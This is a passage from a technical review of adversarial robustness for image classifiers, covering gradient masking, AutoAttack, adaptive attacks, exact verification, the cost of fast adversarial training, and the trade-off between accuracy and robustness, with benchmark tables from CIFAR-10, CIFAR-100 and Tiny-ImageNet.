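One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that shows which thresholds it exceeds. The encoding jumps at each threshold and is flat in between, so it has no useful gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network cut this to 67%, and a transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is one of the warning signs. Athalye and colleagues then used a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real encoding forwards but replaces each jump with a smooth ramp when computing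 the gradient. This cut accuracy to 30%.

Other defences used randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable. One randomly switched off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), helped cut its accuracy to 0%.

The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and the cascade training of Na and colleagues kept 15% at about half that limit. Athalye and colleagues concluded that PGD training does not obfuscate gradients. Their attacks fooled the network on some images but did not disprove its claimed accuracy, and Mądry and colleagues had already tested for all five signs of masking. The thermometer network kept only 30%, so adding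 the encoding to adversarial training had reduced robustness, because the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

Many-step training can still mask gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes work by Li and colleagues in which training with TRADES produced masked gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and penalty strengths.

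Passing all five tests does not prove that a defence is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied a defence that had passed them all by adding random noise inside the network. On 100 classes of ImageNet at 4/255, the noise seemed to raise accuracy under PGD-10 from 50.9% to 60.4%. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 42.6%, below that of the same network without noise. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs they listed might not cover every case.

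### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so its strength does not depend on careful tuning. Croce and Hein chose attacks that tend to fail on different networks from one another.

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy.
- APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss and aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
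- FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, and tries up to 5,000 changes per image.

The first three take 100 steps per run. APGD begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and later shortens them to search more closely. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it did not change it at the last check and the best loss has not improved since then. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

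Long first steps help in the one-dimensional example of gradient masking, where PGD with steps of 2 alternated between 0 and 2. APGD begins with steps of 16 and carries over part of its previous move. Starting from 0, it goes to 8, then −2, then −8, where the loss is highest.

The loss matters more than the step size. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks trained to resist changes capped per pixel. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best of their standard PGD settings and 54.0% under APGD. Switching APGD to the new loss lowered it to 48.5%.

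Cross-entropy fails when a network is extremely confident. Write z_i for the score of class i and p_i for its probability. The gradient for an image of class y is

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If p_y is almost 1, every coefficient is almost 0, and a computer may round them all to exactly 0. Multiplying every score by 100 can cause this without changing a single prediction. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 300, 100 and 0, and the second class's probability drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for the usual 32-bit numbers. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids the problem:

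$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is −2/3 both before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the image. (The version with a target class has a slightly different denominator.)

Rounding can still produce zero gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found them in networks trained on voting data, where the networks often gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1. On one network, APGD's success rate did not rise steadily as the budget grew. To overcome the zero gradients, the paper used a modified version of the DLR loss, because the standard formula needs a third class.

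### What each attack catches

The table gives results from Croce and Hein for five CIFAR-10 networks at about 8/255. Zhang and Wang proposed feature scattering in 2019. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so its scores jump when the image changes slightly.

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
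| FGSM-RS | 83.3% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.7% | 53.3% | 43.2% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

For the PGD and FGSM-RS networks, the three gradient-based attacks gave very similar results and Square Attack was weaker, as expected when gradients are useful. The network from Atzmon and colleagues had zero gradients at almost every pixel under cross-entropy, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack was by far the strongest attack. Square Attack uses random search, which does not need a smooth loss, only input changes that sometimes move the scores in the right direction.

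AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 networks from published papers. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. APGD-DLR was the most reliable single attack, never more than 12 points behind the best one, while APGD-CE was 89 points behind on one network.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a conclusive one. An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that testing with attacks that ignore the defence is necessary but gives very limited evidence of robustness.

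*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 defences from leading conferences, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Many of the earlier tests reused an attack that had broken an older defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded, so even finding the highest loss could have missed adversarial examples. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and most were PGD with a better loss.

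Testing a defence requires an adaptive attack whenever the defence does something that standard attacks don't account for, such as using a step with no useful gradient, making random choices, rejecting suspicious images with a detector, or combining several models. In 2024, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* examined a network that combines predictions from several noisy versions of an image. Adaptive attacks cut its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. FGSM, R+FGSM and PGD training change only the weights of an ordinary network, so AutoAttack suits them better than it suits most defences.

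Researchers disagree about whether adaptive attacks can be automated. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that they cannot. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a program that searches for attacks suited to a given defence. It found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences and did about as well or better on the rest. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the same task. The best agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Language models have improved a great deal since March 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

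### Exact verification

Attacks lower the upper bound on robustness, while a proof can establish the true value. A network built from ReLUs is linear except where a ReLU switches on or off, and mixed-integer linear programming can describe each switch exactly. Let a be the input to a ReLU, r its output, and l < 0 < u the lowest and highest values that a could take within the budget. A variable s, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the ReLU is on:

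$$r \ge 0,\quad r \ge a,\quad r \le u\,s,\quad r \le a - l\,(1-s).$$

These conditions force r to be 0 when s is 0 and to equal a when s is 1. For each wrong class, the solver searches for the allowed image that maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score. If the maximum is negative for every wrong class, no adversarial example exists within the budget. If it is positive for any of them, the solver has found an adversarial example.

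The difficulty is that n undecided ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states, and a larger perturbation budget leaves more ReLUs undecided.

Wong and colleagues verified MNIST networks with two small convolutional layers and one layer of 100 units. The table compares the exact results with those of PGD attacks on networks trained at a budget of 0.3.

| Training | PGD attack, ε = 0.1 | Exact, ε = 0.1 | PGD attack, ε = 0.3 |
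|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.7% | 96.7% | 89.9% |
| FGSM-RS | 97.5% | 96.8% | 88.8% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the PGD attack overestimated robustness by at most one percentage point. The error can be larger at 0.3, where robustness can only be estimated with attacks. When Croce and Hein attacked an FGSM-RS network from the same paper at 0.3, they measured 82.9% accuracy instead of the reported 88.8%, mainly because of Square Attack. For the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy fell by only about one point.

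Less exact methods can prove a lower bound on robustness at larger budgets. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, one network trained for such proofs was proven to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.3%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 94.0%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures.

### Diagnosing a suspicious result

In their 2026 benchmark, Pan and Yao trained each method with three random seeds. On CIFAR-10, ELLE, a single-step method that encourages the loss to stay close to linear, averaged 47.2 ± 8.8% accuracy under PGD-50 but 32.5 ± 25.3% under AutoAttack. ELLE's gap between the two attacks was almost 15 percentage points, compared with 2 to 6 for most other methods.

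A large gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack suggests that PGD is missing adversarial examples, and a large spread across runs suggests that this happened in only some of them. SSAT, another method in the benchmark, had a large gap but a small spread. Its accuracy was 51.5 ± 0.6% under PGD-50 and 38.3 ± 1.6% under AutoAttack, so all three runs probably shared the same weakness.

The averages and spreads let us estimate ELLE's separate runs. Pan describes the spreads as sample standard deviations. If two runs score a and the third scores b, the mean is (2a + b)/3 and the sample standard deviation is |a − b|/√3. Solving for a and b gives the last two columns.

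| Measurement | Reported for ELLE | Two similar runs | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 77.8 ± 8.8% | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| PGD-10 | 50.7 ± 3.5% | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| PGD-50 | 47.2 ± 8.8% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| AutoAttack | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 47.0% | 3.3% |

The assumption that two runs were equal makes little difference. If no run scored above 50.5% under AutoAttack, the best average in the benchmark, then the worst run must have scored between 3.3% and 3.6%, and none of the three networks would have scored close to the average of 32.5%.

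The third run looks like catastrophic overfitting because it has high clean accuracy, moderate accuracy under PGD and almost none under AutoAttack. The two runs that collapsed in Pan's reset experiment showed the same pattern, with clean accuracy above 92%, about 25% under PGD-50 and less under AutoAttack. The two runs that did not collapse had about 80% clean accuracy and 55% under PGD-50.

The ELLE runs would have to be checked separately to confirm that the same seed produced all the unusual values, since averages cannot reveal this. On that seed's network, PGD with more steps, more restarts and the DLR loss should bring accuracy down towards 3%. Adversarial examples transferred from the two healthy runs might also lower its accuracy more than PGD does, which would be direct evidence of masking. If the seed with the low AutoAttack score had ordinary clean and PGD accuracy, an evaluation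 error would be a more likely explanation. Measuring gradient directions would not settle the matter, because in one of Pan's collapsed runs the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD was still 0.85 at the end of training.

### A test procedure

The order below puts quick tests first, because they can expose a broken attack before anyone spends time on slow ones.

1. Fix the budget, then measure the largest change in every altered image. An early version of the evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" had a bug that made changes ten times too large, which made the defence look weaker than it was.
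2. Run FGSM, then PGD with more and more steps and several random starts. Accuracy should fall and then level off. Gonçalves used between 1 and 200 steps. Stopping early is risky, as the misleading three-step attack on Pan's collapsed network showed.
3. Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero. Gonçalves went from 2/255 to 64/255. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is failing and the earlier results are unreliable.
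4. Try transferred examples and random search. Neither uses the network's own gradient, so if either beats PGD, that gradient is misleading. *Keep It Real* (2025) exposed a defence based on image compression in this way. It did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under attacks that used none or borrowed them from a substitute.
5. Run AutoAttack and report its four parts separately as well as together. The combined score gives the tightest bound, and the differences between the parts help to show why other attacks failed.
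6. Design an attack for anything unusual in the defence. Use BPDA for steps without a useful gradient and EOT for random ones, because AutoAttack's standard version does neither.
7. Repeat the tests on every trained network and publish each result. One collapsed run can disappear into an average, as it probably did for ELLE.
8. Where the network is small enough, verify it exactly at the largest budget the solver can handle. This takes the most computing time, but it is the only step that can rule out an attack nobody has thought of.

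## What robustness costs in time and clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks take longer to train than ordinary ones and misclassify more unaltered images. The extra time depends mainly on the number of gradient steps in the training attack. The loss of clean accuracy is harder to explain, and researchers disagree about whether better methods could avoid it.

### Counting passes

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which gives the loss on a batch, and a backward pass, which gives the gradient of that loss. If the two passes together count as one unit of computation, an attack with K gradient steps takes K units, and the weight update takes one more.

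| Training method | Attack | Weight update | Total per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM, R+FGSM, FGSM-RS, N-FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-7 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Random steps add almost no time because they need no gradient. By this count, training with PGD-7 should take four times as long as training with FGSM, and PGD-10 5.5 times as long. Measured ratios can be somewhat lower, probably because some work, such as loading images, does not grow with the number of attack steps. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists 780 minutes for ordinary training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for PGD-7, which is about seven times as long instead of the expected eight.

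Fewer passes explain only a small part of the largest speed-ups. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with about 80 hours for the PGD network of 2017. That is 800 times faster, but replacing PGD-7 with a one-step attack accounts for a factor of only about four. Much of the rest came from a different network and from two techniques that speed up any kind of training: a cyclic learning rate, which reduces the number of epochs needed, and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same techniques, PGD-7 training took 69 minutes and FGSM-RS took 12.

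### "Free" training

PGD training uses only the input gradient from the backward pass in each attack step, and only the weight gradients from the final pass. Computing both in the same pass takes very little extra work, because backpropagation has already reached the first layer when it computes that layer's weight gradients. "Free" training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed, uses both gradients from every pass.

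1. Take a batch of images x and the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch. At the very start of training, δ is zero.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass on x + δ, and keep both gradients.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss. Move every coordinate of δ by ε in the direction of the input gradient's sign, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch until it has had m passes, then move to the next batch.

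To keep the total computation the same, the trainer divides the number of epochs by m, the number of passes on each batch. With m = 8, a run of 200 epochs is cut to 25.

The attack is cruder than PGD. The weights change between its steps, so each step follows a gradient computed for slightly older weights. The first pass on a new batch also uses a perturbation made for different images. The table gives Shafahi and colleagues' results for the wide network at 8/255.

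| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| "Free", m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| "Free", m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| "Free", m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

Repeating each batch more times (a larger m) improved robustness up to m = 8 but lowered clean accuracy throughout. Some of that loss comes from the repetition itself. When Shafahi and colleagues repeated batches without any attack, clean accuracy also fell, slightly for small m and sharply for large m. They had worried that the network might forget some images in the long gap before it saw them again.

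On CIFAR-100, "free" training with m = 8 gave higher accuracy than PGD-7 training on both clean images (62.1% versus 59.9%) and attacked images (25.9% versus 22.8%). Masked gradients do not seem to explain its robustness, since PGD-20 with 20 random starts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 46.5%, and the loss was smooth around the images that Shafahi and colleagues plotted. They also trained an ImageNet network with 40% accuracy under PGD in two days on four GPUs, whereas two earlier projects had used 53 and 128 GPUs.

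"Free" training adds almost no time to a long ordinary run, but long runs are no longer necessary. "Free" training took 21 minutes on CIFAR-10 with the faster techniques of Wong and colleagues, and reached 46.2% robust accuracy. FGSM-RS reached 46.1% in 12 minutes, with clean accuracy five points higher. Researchers still use "free" training as a baseline. *SORA* runs it for ten epochs with eight passes per batch, so the network processes each image 80 times.

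### The methods under equal conditions

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the networks, schedules and training data differ. For the FastAT Benchmark of April 2026, Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them all the same way. On CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-18, 100 epochs, a perturbation budget of 8/255, no extra data and three random seeds. One of the methods is LIET, a one-step method that Pan and Yao proposed with two colleagues in 2025. It is meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting by removing label information during training.

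| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.7% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| "Free" | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |

N-FGSM, a one-step method, is 3.4 points more robust than plain PGD but 2.7 points less robust than PGD with weight averaging. Whether one-step training matches PGD therefore depends on which PGD result is the fair comparison. This is unclear because the benchmark's description lists PGD both with and without weight averaging, despite stating that every method uses it.

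The memory figures are more helpful. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD used 1.30 GB, while FGSM, FGSM-RS, N-FGSM and averaged PGD each used 1.39 GB. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain PGD used 4.47 GB and the other four each used 4.56 GB. The difference is 0.09 GB on both datasets, although total memory use is more than three times as high on Tiny-ImageNet. This would make sense if the other four methods store extra copies of the weights, whose size barely depends on image size. In a later paper, Pan also describes the benchmark's FGSM network as one that averaging rescued. Plain PGD is therefore almost certainly the only one of the five without averaging, and the single-step methods are more fairly compared with averaged PGD.

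In that comparison, LIET comes within half a point of PGD's robustness and takes 37% of PGD's time. N-FGSM takes 28% of PGD's time but is clearly less robust. "Free" training matches PGD only when PGD is used without averaging.

The two PGD rows also suggest how much averaging contributes, since both use the same rule for choosing the final network. Averaging added 6.2 points under AutoAttack and about 1% to the training time, and it lowered clean accuracy by three points. Some of this may be due to the benchmark's softened labels, because its description treats softening and averaging as a pair, so plain PGD may lack both. Averaging can also change which other techniques work. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that data augmentation significantly improved robust accuracy when combined with averaging, contrary to earlier findings.

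Plain FGSM looks better in the table than it would in ordinary use because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that does best under PGD-10 on held-out images. In Pan's repeats of the FGSM runs, the weights collapsed about a fifth of the way through training, so the final network would have had almost no robustness. The version the benchmark kept probably came from early in training, which would explain its low clean accuracy.

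The same rule may have rescued one of the three FGSM-RS runs. The averages and spreads fit two runs with about 46% accuracy under AutoAttack and a third with 37%. The same calculation gives the third run about 43% accuracy under PGD-10 and 72% on clean images. Plain FGSM scored 37%, 43% and 69% on the same three measures, so the third run probably collapsed early too. Without that run, FGSM-RS would be less than two points behind N-FGSM.

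### Harder datasets

The benchmark also covers CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with the same budget. The next table includes NuAT, a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, NuAT was the most robust fast method in the benchmark, with 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
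|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.5% | 16.6% | 40.0% | 14.9% |
| FGSM-RS | 49.0% | 21.4% | 43.9% | 16.3% |
| N-FGSM | 53.2% | 24.9% | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| "Free" | 49.0% | 21.8% | 36.1% | 13.5% |
| NuAT | 52.6% | 14.4% | 26.6% | 10.2% |
| LIET | 50.5% | 26.6% | 44.8% | 19.9% |
| PGD | 59.1% | 21.4% | 51.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 57.6% | 26.9% | 48.1% | 19.8% |

Pan and Yao write that the rankings are broadly the same on all three datasets, but there are large exceptions. NuAT fell from first among the fast methods to last, below plain FGSM. "Free" training also fell below plain FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet. ELLE, which had the lowest average on CIFAR-10 because of its one bad run, was level with N-FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet.

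Some of these changes may come from settings that suit only one dataset. Pan used a penalty like NuAT's in a new method and found that the penalty strength that worked on CIFAR-10 gave only 11% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100. Reducing the strength to a quarter raised this to 26%. A method that needs new settings for each dataset also takes more time than a single training run suggests, because each trial requires another run.

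LIET is about as robust as averaged PGD on all three datasets. Its 0.1-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet is well within the variation between runs. But its clean accuracy is lower by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 7.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, so comparing only robustness and time makes this one-step method look better than it is. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM is one point less robust than averaged PGD but only 0.6 points less accurate on clean images, and it took 8,163 seconds compared with 28,573.

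Later results are slightly better for one-step training. Pan's method, which resets the weights after a collapse, reached 50.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. It needs three forward passes per batch and takes about half as long as PGD. Its lead over averaged PGD on CIFAR-100 is only a quarter of a percentage point, and Pan chose the penalty strengths after comparing many settings under AutoAttack. The PGD figure came from the benchmark without similar tuning, so the lead is weak evidence that Pan's method is better.

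### Why clean accuracy falls

Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there are few training images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, varied the number of training images and saw this benefit most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than normally trained ones. This fits early results in which FGSM training improved clean accuracy on MNIST and reduced it on ImageNet.

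Their explanation is that many weak features can be very informative together but easy for an attacker to reverse. They illustrate this with an artificial two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the many weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

When η = 0.3, a single weak feature has the right sign only 62% of the time. But for an example with label +1, the average of 100 such features has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1. The average has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

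An attacker who can change every feature by ε lowers this average by ε. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign.

| Attacker's budget ε | Mean of the average after the attack | Accuracy of the weak features | Accuracy of the strong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 50.0% | 95% |
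| 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1% | 95% |

Up to a budget of about 0.14, the weak features are the better choice even under attack. At larger budgets, a robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

No other combination of the features can avoid this at a budget of 0.6. The attacker can shift the weak features of a +1 example by exactly the distance between the two class means, which gives them the same distribution as those of a −1 example. If the strong feature is right, the attacked example then looks just like a clean −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that outputs +1 for both is right about the attacked example and wrong about the clean one. The strong feature is right in 95% of attacked +1 examples and wrong in 5% of clean −1 examples, so every 19 points of robust accuracy come with a loss of at least one point of clean accuracy.

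Tsipras and colleagues prove the general version. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the budget is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\times\,\text{clean error}.$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean examples can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier can reach using the strong feature alone. More data would not remove the limit, which holds even when the exact distribution is known.

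They also prove that ordinary training of a linear classifier on this problem gives less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training finds the strong feature. Linear classifiers on MNIST showed a similar pattern, in that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label and adversarial training did not. Using only the more informative pixels made a classifier robust without adversarial training, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. Deep networks on photographs are much harder to inspect, so the artificial problem provides only a possible explanation for their loss of accuracy.

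### TRADES and the weight on robustness

If the two goals conflict, it helps to control the balance between them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors into two kinds:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary. The two add up exactly to the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, because each such image falls into only one of these groups.

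Applying it to the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results gives the next table. AutoAttack may miss some harmful changes, so the boundary errors are lower bounds.

| Training method | Natural error | Boundary error | Share of correct answers lost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.8% | 31.9% | 46% |
| N-FGSM | 21.4% | 30.8% | 39% |
| LIET | 19.3% | 30.7% | 38% |
| PGD | 14.6% | 41.0% | 48% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 17.6% | 31.9% | 39% |

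N-FGSM and LIET have slightly lower boundary errors than averaged PGD, but they are less robust overall because they misclassify more images before any attack. Closing that gap on CIFAR-10 may depend more on improving clean accuracy than on using a stronger training attack. Plain PGD, by contrast, has the lowest natural error and the highest boundary error.

TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from this split, has one term for each kind of error. With more than two classes, its usual form is

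$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where p_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second looks for the allowed change that alters the network's answer most, and it does not use the label. PGD training, by contrast, asks for the correct label on the attacked image. (The 2019 paper writes the weight as 1/λ, so a small λ means a large β.)

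A large weight β can make training favour a network that ignores the image. Suppose there are two classes and a network gives the correct one a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the attacked one. Its first term is 0.11 and its divergence is 0.23. A second network that always gives each class 50% has a first term of 0.69 and a divergence of zero, so its total is 0.69 whatever the value of β. The first network's total is lower with β = 1, at 0.33, but higher with β = 6, at 1.46. The totals are equal at β = 2.6, and above that value training would favour the second network.

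Zhang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which stripes of width ε, alternating between two classes, cover the line from 0 to 1. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has natural and robust errors of 50%. As the weight on robustness grows, TRADES moves from the first solution to the second.

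The effect of β is less predictable on real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared several values of β on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, and on a subset of ImageNet's classes at 0.005. Every network was attacked with PGD-10.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet subset, clean | ImageNet subset, attacked |
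|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 43.5% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 92.3% | 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 90.8% | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 82.1% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing β from 1 to 6 improved robustness by five points and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. On the ImageNet subset, increasing it from 1 to 3 improved robustness and lowered clean accuracy, as intended, but increasing it further lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. With a small network on MNIST, β = 6 gave worse results than β = 1 on both clean and attacked digits.

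The divergence can also work poorly when there are many classes. *THAT* (2021) points out that it sums contributions from every class, so on a dataset like ImageNet the many classes with tiny probabilities can dominate the total. Much of the training then goes toward matching probabilities that hardly affect the prediction. The paper instead compares the internal features of the clean and attacked images, where the large values matter most.

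### Is the trade-off inherent?

Yang and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness do not have to conflict on real images. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, defined as the largest difference in any one colour value. The table gives these distances in units of 1/255, like the perturbation budgets.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
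|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| ImageNet subset | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

These figures leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and the ImageNet subset. All the distances are more than twice the budget, so an attacker cannot move images from two different classes to the same point.

A perfect classifier provably exists whenever classes are at least 2r apart. It assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. After a change of at most r, an image is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so it is still classified correctly (apart from exact ties at the limit). For CIFAR-10, r is about 27/255, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

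On this view, the artificial problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed is unrealistic because its classes overlap. The strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features can take any value, so the same example can belong to either class.

Yang and colleagues instead blame the training methods, which generalise poorly. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 99.8% accurate on clean training images and 83.5% on clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 93.5% and 43.5%. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed these gaps. Adding it to TRADES at β = 6 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Adding it to PGD training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. The best clean accuracy of any robust network with dropout was 86.4%, seven points below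 ordinary training.

The measured distances are weaker evidence than they seem. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) argues that datasets may look well separated only because they are small. Some real cats look like dogs, for example, but few appear in the data. Yang and colleagues accept that their result does not guarantee perfect accuracy on all possible images, but argue that close pairs are too rare to affect the test sets.

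A calculation with the artificial problem suggests that rare pairs are not the only difficulty. With the 100 weak features and η = 0.3 used above, each weak feature differs between two examples from opposite classes by a normally distributed amount with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 1.41. The absolute difference is below 1.2 about 56% of the time, so the chance that all 100 are below 1.2 is about 10⁻²⁵. A sample of 50,000 examples has about 600 million pairs from opposite classes, so it will almost certainly contain no pair closer than 1.2, twice the budget of 0.6. The sample would pass the separation test, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on this problem.

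The test is easy to pass because two examples count as far apart if they differ greatly in just one coordinate. It also does not measure whether a test image is close to training images of its own class. The perfect classifier in the proof uses the distance to every possible member of a class, and the distance to the training images alone may be a poor substitute.

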